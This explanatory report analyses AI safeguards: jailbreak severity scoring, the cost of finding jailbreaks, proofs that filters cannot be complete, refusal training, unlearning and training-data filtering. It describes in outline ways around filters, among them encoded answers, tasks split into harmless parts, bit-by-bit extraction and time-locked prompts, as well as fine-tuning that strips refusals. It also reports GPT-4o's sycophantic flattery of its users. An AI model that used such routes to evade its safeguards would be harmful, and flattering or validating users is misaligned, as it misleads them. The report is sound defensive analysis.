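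A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests. Fable's biology safeguards originally blocked almost every question about biology, because Anthropic wanted to release the model before it had a more precise filter. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic said the new version still generally caught harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it gave no figure for missed attacks. The change mainly helped patients, students and doctors, while biologists doing work such as virology or drug design still got the weaker model.

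### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over Fable was partly about severity, and companies and governments had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, proposed a scale that scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker public models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
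| Breadth: how many different attacks it helps with | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort an attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

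The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, when the developer has no quick fix because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability of the model.

Capability gain matters most, because a finding that scores zero on it is rated informational overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that helped someone find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

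If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero too, the draft's lowest rating, even though that jailbreak led to a worldwide suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it makes sense to judge a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing tools. Officials could still object that the score reflects only what testers have found so far, and a new technique may lead to something worse before anyone has scored it.

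In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it resembles CVSS, the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, and covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

### Why filters need rate limits

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI built a toolkit that recombined parts of known jailbreaks, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cybersecurity.

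FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity for $24 and found an attack that worked in every field tested for $58. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These costs reflect all of a model's safeguards, including its training, so they don't isolate the effect of classifiers.

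They also assume an attacker of limited skill. The UK's AI Security Institute often needed only hours to break GPT-5.6 before its release, so some attackers could probably spend less than $14,000.

A filter that stops nearly every attempt can still fail if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the company suspends the account after ten attempts, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker with ten such accounts can still make 100 attempts and has the same 63% chance as before.

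Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails once will probably fail again if the attacker just repeats it, so persistence is less useful than the calculation suggests. But attackers also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Rate limits and suspensions help in both cases because they give the attacker fewer chances to learn.

A company can also watch for users who keep setting off its classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if one of those users finds a way through, as Anthropic suggested after the 2025 demonstration. This works best against people developing new techniques, because they are likely to attract attention before they succeed.

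False positives make suspension risky, however. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, spend all day sending requests that look like an attacker's. A provider that automatically suspended accounts after a few blocked requests would lose many customers who do legitimate security work.

Outside reports can also reveal jailbreaks that monitoring misses. After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable's cybersecurity jailbreaks, though AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that the programme doesn't pay people for reports. A report helps only if the company acts on it. On December 5, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) carried a security researcher's complaint that a way around the protections of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company wasn't answering emails. The researcher said they had described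 several bypasses in July. This is one person's account, and it doesn't show how serious the bypass was.

Monitoring also requires access to what customers type. With Fable, Anthropic began keeping customer data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". In September it introduced a system for businesses that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*.

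## Can any input filter be complete?

Classifiers improved between 2025 and 2026, but they still miss some attacks and block some harmless requests. A complete filter would make neither mistake. Avoiding one is easy, since a filter that blocks everything never misses an attack. Computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter can avoid both. How much these proofs matter to companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic depends largely on those assumptions.

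### Undecidable questions

A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. The best-known example is whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which is called the halting problem. Running the program can't always answer this, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

A filter that has to recognise harmful code faces a similar difficulty. Suppose a company had a checker that could always tell whether a program deletes people's files. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes the files if the verdict is "harmless", and does nothing if the verdict is "harmful". Either verdict is wrong, so no such checker can exist. The computer scientist Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no program can correctly identify every computer virus.

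Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows more generally that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program can tell in every case which ones do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies this to chatbots. People give chatbots code and ask them to write it, so a filter that judges text by its meaning must sometimes judge what a program would do, and no filter can always get that right. The theorem covers only programs and instructions precise enough to work like programs, so it does not show that a filter must misjudge requests for rude jokes.

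It also doesn't apply to rules about a text's wording. A computer can always check whether a prompt contains a listed phrase, so a blocklist can enforce its rule perfectly. Microsoft's blocklist for Copilot Designer failed because its rule covered too few prompts.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any possible text, a perfect filter for its output exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks all the forbidden ones also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

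A filter can make infinitely many errors and still make them rarely, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven from one to a million. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error rate. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle prompts of limited length. In practice, though, it is still hard to judge what an unfamiliar program will do, as developers of antivirus software know.

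### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues therefore proved a second result, which holds for texts of limited length. Two friends might agree that "the weather is lovely" means "the party starts at eight". Nobody else reading the message could tell that it is about a party. Similarly, a user could ask a model to encode a forbidden answer as an innocent-looking one.

The researchers argue that a filter should treat an encoded answer as forbidden if the user can decode it. But an output filter cannot determine which codes the user knows, and for any innocent answer, some code would turn it into a forbidden one. To be certain of stopping every forbidden answer, the filter would have to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter receives only the answer.

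Anthropic built its exchange classifier, which reads the question and the answer together, in response to a simple form of this method. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) accept in *Position*, a later version of the 2023 paper, that their strict result does not cover such filters. But a filter of this kind still has to work out what the code in the question does, and a complicated enough code is itself a program, so the filter cannot always succeed.

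### Splitting a task into harmless parts

A user can also get forbidden information without asking for it directly. Suppose a bakery's chatbot is not allowed to reveal the full recipe for the bakery's lemon cake. A customer asks in one conversation how much flour a lemon sponge needs, in another how long to bake it, and in a third how to make a lemon glaze. These are ordinary baking questions, and a chatbot that refused them would be little use to home bakers. But together the answers give the customer something close to the recipe.

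Glukhov and colleagues use the term "Mosaic Prompts" for splitting a task into questions asked in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time never receives the whole task. Checking everything a user has asked would not be enough either, because the user could spread the questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots.

To split a task, the customer has to know which questions to ask and how the answers fit together. In the researchers' extreme example, a model will supply every letter of the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the forbidden text can put the letters in the right order. Splitting is most useful to someone who understands the task and wants to save work, because a novice may not know what the parts are.

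In the worst case, a user could extract a text, such as a recipe, even from a chatbot that can answer only "yes" or "no". Computers store text as binary digits, usually eight for each plain English character, so the user could ask for the recipe one digit at a time, with "yes" standing for one and "no" for zero. A recipe of 500 characters would take 4,000 questions, or 20 days at the 200 turns a day that Bing allowed in March 2023. The method works only if the model converts text to digits reliably and the input filter lets such odd questions through.

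The researchers' proposed solution is to accept only requests from an approved list. An email assistant might offer templates such as "schedule a meeting with [attendees] on [date]", and its developer could check each template in advance. This can provide guarantees for a narrow tool. But the researchers acknowledge that strict templates for both requests and answers would turn the model into a large lookup table, and that checking every combination could require unreasonable resources.

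### Hiding a request in a time lock

Filters are also limited because they have less computing power than the models they guard. Companies keep filters small because a large one would add cost and delay to every request. According to *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), a filter has to accept or reject a prompt quickly after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model can reason about it at much greater length.

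In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this gap with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but can't be solved without a set amount of computation. The best-known version, published in 1996, uses repeated squaring.

For example, start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and this provides a shortcut:

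- Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024.
- Number theory allows the maker to replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4.
- 2^4 is 16, which the maker can reach in two squarings.

Anyone can factor 77, but real puzzles use the product of two enormous primes, which is extremely hard to factor. They can also require billions of squarings, and extra computers don't help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before. The puzzle's maker uses the final number as a key to encrypt a message.

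The theorem assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A puzzle is secure if nobody can learn anything about the hidden message in much less than the set time, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, though decades of experience support the assumption. Cryptographers have also built time-lock puzzles from other hard problems, including one they expect to withstand quantum computers.

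In outline, the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the result as a string of random digits.
2. Language models normally use random numbers to choose their words. The attacker uses the puzzle's digits instead and generates an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem.
3. The target model works backwards from the wording of the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

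The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks just like a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues proved that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model that can be attacked with harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the harmless ones. Such a filter can block the attack only by blocking harmless prompts too. The model almost always behaves like a normal chatbot when it gets an ordinary prompt, so routine testing would be unlikely to expose the hidden behaviour.

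"Much faster" here means taking far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps the model takes and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, filters limited to far fewer than a million steps would fail against a model that took a trillion. A filter that took a tenth as many steps as the model might well fall outside the theorem.

The researchers conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals", where "internals" means the model's architecture and weights. In their view, a system's judgement about what is safe cannot be separated from its intelligence. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper from a year later, adds that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, and that government auditors should have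 access to models' weights.

The advice on resources goes further than the proof. The theorem compares how long a filter and a model compute on the same prompt, so it is little help in deciding how a company should divide its budget. The researchers also did not prove that a filter as powerful as the model would work. They ask why anyone who had such a filter and could trust it would still need the untrusted model.

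### How far the proofs reach

The time-lock theorem shows that a model with this weakness can exist. It does not show that any given deployed model is already open to jailbreaks, as Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch. The proof uses a model modified to search every prompt for a hidden puzzle. The Quanta Magazine headline *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the theorem.

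The result matters most to someone who has to filter a model they cannot inspect, such as a regulator or a business that buys access to it. A company that filters its own model has an advantage because it controlled the training, although it still cannot fully interpret the weights.

Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but note that attackers have exploited contrived-looking flaws before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a type of flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

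More direct evidence came in October 2025, when the Berkeley researcher Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues hid forbidden requests in a code that the model could decode but the filter could not. Quanta Magazine reports that this worked on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Google and xAI have since released newer models. The attack exploited the gap in computing power between the filter and the model, but it used no real cryptography and lacked the perfect disguise described in the theorem. A filter could block any text it cannot decode, but it would then also block requests for help with a puzzle.

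The table shows which safeguards each result limits.

| Result | Input filters | Output filters | The model's own refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable behaviour of programs | Limited | Limited | Limited, because the model is also a program |
| Answers in code | Not directly limited | Limited if the filter reads only the answer | Not limited, because the model starts from the plain answer |
| Tasks split into parts | Limited unless the filter blocks the harmless parts too | Limited in the same way | Limited in the same way |
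| Time-locked requests | Limited if the filter is much faster than the model | Not limited if the answer is openly harmful | Not limited, because the model has to unlock the request to answer it |

A company that also checks the model's answers could therefore still stop a time-locked request for, say, a weapon recipe. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters. It holds even for filters more powerful than the model, but only where the harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the firm turn away certain kinds of customer. The violence in ChatGPT's gory pictures was plainly visible, so OpenAI can't use this theorem to excuse its failure to catch them. The researchers also found similar limits for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

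The time-lock theorem doesn't apply to the model's own refusals, but those refusals can still fail. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok had enough computing power to decode Fairoze's requests and answered them anyway. Wolf et al. (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a separate limit on the model itself. As Glukhov and colleagues summarise it, if a model has any chance of producing harmful output, some prompt will make that output likely. Retraining that only makes the behaviour rarer does not remove this limit.

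Safeguards that monitor the model's internal signals are harder to classify. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes external filters as the best option for someone who can't see inside a model, and looks for harm in the model's internal states instead. Anthropic's linear probe and some of OpenAI's monitors already do this. The time-lock theorem does not cover these safeguards, because it assumes a filter without access to the weights. But no comparable proof shows that they work. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their analysis because they saw no way to get clear guarantees from them.

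### Making attacks expensive

Security engineers would reply that a defence only has to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Even the time-lock puzzle is secure only in this sense, since anyone willing to do the computation can open it. If FAR.AI's estimates are right, a company that raises the price of a universal jailbreak from $24 to more than $14,000 has done something useful, even though its filter still has gaps.

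Glukhov and colleagues partly accept this. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that attackers may not reliably find the cases that undecidable rules leave open, so requiring a filter to verify every text may be too strict. They are more worried about coded answers and split tasks, which they think attackers could use reliably.

Making attacks difficult is a weaker defence when thousands of people can copy an attack that one person found. The users who copied one another's @Grok prompts, for example, needed almost no effort. Difficulty is also less reassuring when a single successful attack could help someone build a weapon.

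Amer and colleagues argue that no output filter can exactly enforce a rule that bans an AI system from producing a kind of harmful text defined by its meaning or effect. The filter will either let some forbidden text through or block some permitted text. They recommend that people who write rules for AI systems replace such absolute bans with a tolerated error rate, and specify the kind of use and the kind of attacker it applies to. They also warn that a stricter filter is not always safer, because the answers it blocks may include warnings or remedies that somebody needs.

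For systems that act on a user's behalf, they suggest checking actions as well as text. A company that wants to stop an email assistant from sending files to strangers could try to predict which prompts would lead to that, or it could have a program check the recipient of every outgoing message and stop any that is not on an approved list. A computer can enforce the second rule perfectly because it checks each message just before it goes out and doesn't have to predict anything. This method works only when the harmful step happens inside a system the company controls, so it cannot stop a person from reading dangerous instructions and carrying them out elsewhere.

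## Would retraining fix the flaw, and what would it cost?

No input filter can block every route to a flaw, so changing the model seems the obvious alternative. Developers retrain their models often, but rarely as the first response to a new exploit. They have sensible reasons for this, and the results of repairs to models since 2025 support some of them. Changing the model has worked best on faults of manner and on specialised knowledge, and much less well on jailbreaks or on dangerous skills that overlap with ordinary ones.

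### The case for leaving the weights alone

OpenAI took at most five days to widen its filter against repeated tokens, and a new line in a system prompt can take effect the same day. Retraining a model takes longer because the developer has to collect examples, run the training and then check that nothing else has changed.

That last check is hard because the weights that produce the faulty answer also produce every other answer, so retraining can have side effects on any of them. A misfiring filter is easier to correct, because someone can identify the requests it blocks and the developer can switch it off, as OpenAI did with the name David Mayer.

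Many dangerous abilities are also useful. A penetration tester and a criminal both need to write working exploits, and a model that has lost the skill can't help either of them. Filters let a company give some customers more freedom than others, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

Developers also argue that a jailbreak is rarely a single fault that someone could repair. OpenAI's bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) reported at the launch that the rewards, which ran from $200 to $20,000, did not cover problems with the models themselves. OpenAI explained in the rules, as quoted by TechTarget, that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need "substantial research and a broader approach". It asked people to report such issues through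 a separate form, so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

OpenAI still draws this distinction. In March 2026 it opened a second bounty for safety problems, which again excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The company may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It makes exceptions for jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation.

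OpenAI is right that a jailbreak is not a discrete bug, since a model has no faulty line of code to rewrite. For the same reason, blocking one prompt doesn't fix the flaw. A real repair therefore takes time, which justifies using a filter in the meantime but not skipping the repair.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It did this in ordinary conversations, so there was no exploit to block and no prompt filter could have contained the flaw.

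OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, a step it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The new system prompt was therefore a stopgap for about two days, until OpenAI changed the weights.

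The flaw came from the training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

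This is good evidence that retraining has unpredictable side effects. OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The same account also weakens the developers' argument that retraining is too slow and disruptive to be a routine repair. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving further training. A company that retrains its main model every few months can include a repair in the next round, even if it needs a filter until then.

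Restoring the old version worked because OpenAI had one without the new fault, but users presumably lost the update's improvements, which included better use of memory and fresher data. A rollback can't fix a flaw that every earlier version shares, such as memorised training data. It also works only if the developer controls every copy. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone who preferred the flattering version could have kept it.

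To prevent a repeat, OpenAI had to change how it trained and tested its models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its "core training techniques and system prompts". It later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad results as a reason to delay a launch.

### What refusal training teaches

To retrain a model against jailbreaks, developers usually collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The model is meant to learn what makes a request harmful, but it may instead learn to react to features that merely accompany harm in the examples.

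*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models do pick up such features. One harmful request in the study asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. A model trained to refuse it might also refuse someone who has lost the key to their own cabinet. The researchers removed the harmful parts of harmful training requests and gave the harmless remainder to two Llama models after refusal training. The models refused many of these harmless requests, but the refusal rate fell as the researchers reworded them to be less like the originals.

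The researchers measured false positives, so their experiment doesn't directly show that a reworded harmful request would get through. But it suggests why one might, since a refusal that depends partly on how closely a request resembles the training examples will be weaker when the wording is unfamiliar. The Llama models in the study are also several years old, and newer models may draw finer distinctions.

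Developers can also make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests by changing the wording of the refusals it is trained on. A typical training refusal begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot assist with this" and then gives a reason. *Refuse without Refusal*, a study from September 2026, found that models trained only on the reasons answered more of the requests that sound dangerous but aren't. To check whether repetition of the same phrase was the problem, the study also tested 15 different phrases in place of one. This helped, but not as much as leaving the phrases out.

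There is also evidence that refusals can hold when users change how they ask. Salespeople sometimes make a large request, expecting a no, so that a smaller one then seems reasonable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this tactic on harmful requests from public benchmarks that the models had refused. The tactic made no model significantly more compliant, and the largest increase was four percentage points, in GPT-5 mini.

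In a small follow-up with six models, the trick raised compliance by 20.5 points when the answer would have been a harmless verdict and lowered it by 11.7 points when the answer would have given the user something practical. Each model answered each prompt only once, and a larger comparison of harmless requests found no clear effect, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the contrast suggests these models were responding to what their answers would provide, not just to the wording.

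Refusal training has improved a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's jailbreak tests show. But persuasion is only one way to attack a model, and a model that resists one technique may fail against another. Training a model on each new jailbreak is much like updating a classifier, except that a mistake in training also affects the model's other answers.

Refusals are also easy to remove once the weights are public, because anyone can then train the model further. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid the available protections. (A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.) Even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a safeguard. One explanation, from a 2023 study quoted in the paper, is that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper"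 around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place.

### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Unlearning is meant to go deeper than refusal by removing the knowledge itself from a finished model. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error in predicting text. A simple form of unlearning reverses this for a "forget set" of unwanted documents while training normally on a "retain set" of everything the model should keep. It adjusts the weights to minimise

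*error on the retain set* − *λ* × *error on the forget set*,

where *λ* sets how strongly the developer wants the model to forget. Because of the minus sign, the training gains by making the model worse at the unwanted text.

Researchers often fine-tune the model again to check whether a method has removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. They call this a relearning attack. The choice of training text matters. Suppose a developer makes a model forget 20 phone numbers from the club newsletter. If a researcher then trains it on all 20 and it recites them, it may have learned them from the new training. Training it on only ten avoids this problem, because if the model then recites the other ten, those must still have been in the weights.

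Unlearning methods have done badly on the stricter kind of test. *SoK* describes work in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts by retraining models on other, independent facts. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) retrained models on text similar but not identical to the forgotten material. Most unlearning methods had pushed accuracy on questions about that material below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. After one pass through the retraining text, accuracy was above 45% with most methods, and after five passes it was around 50%. The study's own method kept it below 40%.

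Later work has made unlearning more durable, but it is still not dependable. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, from February 2026, tested several methods on a benchmark of hazardous biology. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on at most 1,600 pieces of text, the models regained nearly all of the performance that unlearning had removed. The paper reports that none of the methods, including its own, withstood such an attack.

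*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. A model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and these lists vary much more in some directions than in others. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the few dominant directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Changes in the minor directions last longer, so the researchers designed a method that concentrates on them. The method considerably reduced how much knowledge came back and preserved performance on unrelated tasks.

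*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduced a method that slowed the return of forgotten material compared with older methods but fell short of a model retrained without that material. *BLADE* (2026) introduced one that was very good at making models forget invented facts, but its forgetting also weakened after a single round of fine-tuning on the forgotten text.

These attacks require control over the weights, or at least access to a fine-tuning service. A company that keeps its weights private can prevent others from changing them directly and can limit how customers use its fine-tuning service. According to the paper on the Gauss-Newton method, a developer can store the change that unlearning made to the weights and, with little computation, add it again after a customer has fine-tuned the model. This might have helped against the fine-tuning attack that got GPT-3.5 to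 recite its training data, although nobody has tested it on that attack. If the weights are public, the developer can't reapply the change to copies that other people have fine-tuned.

### Keeping the material out of training

If unwanted knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this by training models from scratch with and without text on dangerous biology.

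The training data was filtered in two stages. The first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist of technical terms, and about 92% of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and discarded those about the dangerous topics. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

The strictest version dropped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about one in twelve. A blocklist this crude does much less damage when it filters training data than when it filters a chatbot's prompts, because a model that misses one harmless biology article can learn the same things from others, while a user whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer.

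The models had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, the researchers tested the models with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons, such as how viruses become transmissible. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, they scored about as well as the unfiltered model.

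The filtered models also withstood tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training. The researchers fine-tuned them on the kind of text that the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still had relatively little knowledge of the dangerous topics. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had survived. The team also tested "circuit breaking", which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Even fine-tuning only on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled this safeguard, but it did not affect the filtered models.

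O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection also covers only what the model has memorised. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models easily used it. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, although a person could use the same search engine without the model. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied passages, but no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

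That limitation can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then let the model look it up in a database when working with trusted biologists. This partly answers the objection that changing a model takes an ability away from everyone, at least where the ability consists of facts the model can look up.

Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of harm. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for knowledge than for propensities. The details of how to modify a virus are precise and appear in few documents, so a model trained without those documents won't learn them. A model needs no specialised information to be rude or to go along with a harmful request, and it may need examples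 of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

The experiment was limited to small models with no chat training, and it covered only one subject. By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published exactly what they removed or how well it worked. Filtering also can't repair a model that people are already using.

### Moonshot's hacking test

A much larger test came in October 2026 from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported that the company had deliberately reduced the ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to carry out cyberattacks. The model was to have public weights. Safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, had offered little protection. When British and American government institutes tested K3, it helped develop exploits without objecting, according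 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot trained it further, although the company had not intended this. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text and security exercises in the general training material. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot also trained a version without them. Its test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

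| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material from K3's new training doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the training still raised K3's score by about 48 percentage points. It would have raised it by about 57 with the material included, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

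This effect is much weaker than the one O'Brien and colleagues achieved, and there are two plausible reasons. First, Moonshot filtered late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training was still there. Second, hacking is a different kind of target from virology. Writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, working out why it fails and trying again until something works, and a model learns all of this from ordinary programming. Moonshot changed only the later training, so its results can't show which reason matters more.

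The cuts seem to have done little harm to the model's useful work. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It still codes well, but we can't tell from this score whether it would have done better without the cuts. Security teams also lost some help, which matters because Moonshot itself argues that open models let defenders check old code that nobody else would review.

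A determined attacker with suitable security data and enough computing power could probably retrain the public weights and undo much of the reduction, since the uncut version reached 90.5% from the same starting point. Many attackers wouldn't need to, because 81% is already high and DeepSeek's open model scored higher. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing a model that pushed hacking ability beyond what was already available. It also said the best closed models were still ahead.

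### Matching the repair to the flaw

Whether retraining is the better remedy depends mainly on where the flaw comes from and whether the model needs the same ability for anything else.

| Kind of flaw | What changing the model can do | With public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bad manner in ordinary conversations, such as flattery | Correct the cause in the training | Old copies keep the flaw |
| Private data or specialised knowledge from identifiable documents | Keep it out of the next model by filtering; unlearning mostly hides it in the current one | Filtering lasts well unless someone supplies the missing material; unlearning can fail within a few hundred steps |
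| Obeying jailbreaks | Make refusals more common, with gaps for new techniques | Fine-tuning removes the refusals |
| Dangerous skills that overlap with useful ones | Reduce them somewhat | Further training can probably restore them |

Retraining is clearly better for a flaw like GPT-4o's, because there is no particular prompt for a filter to block. For private phone numbers and much of the biology that could help someone make a weapon, it is better to remove the data before training, if the developer can wait for its next model. Companies build new models all the time, so the wait justifies blocking prompts for some months, but it doesn't justify leaving the data in.

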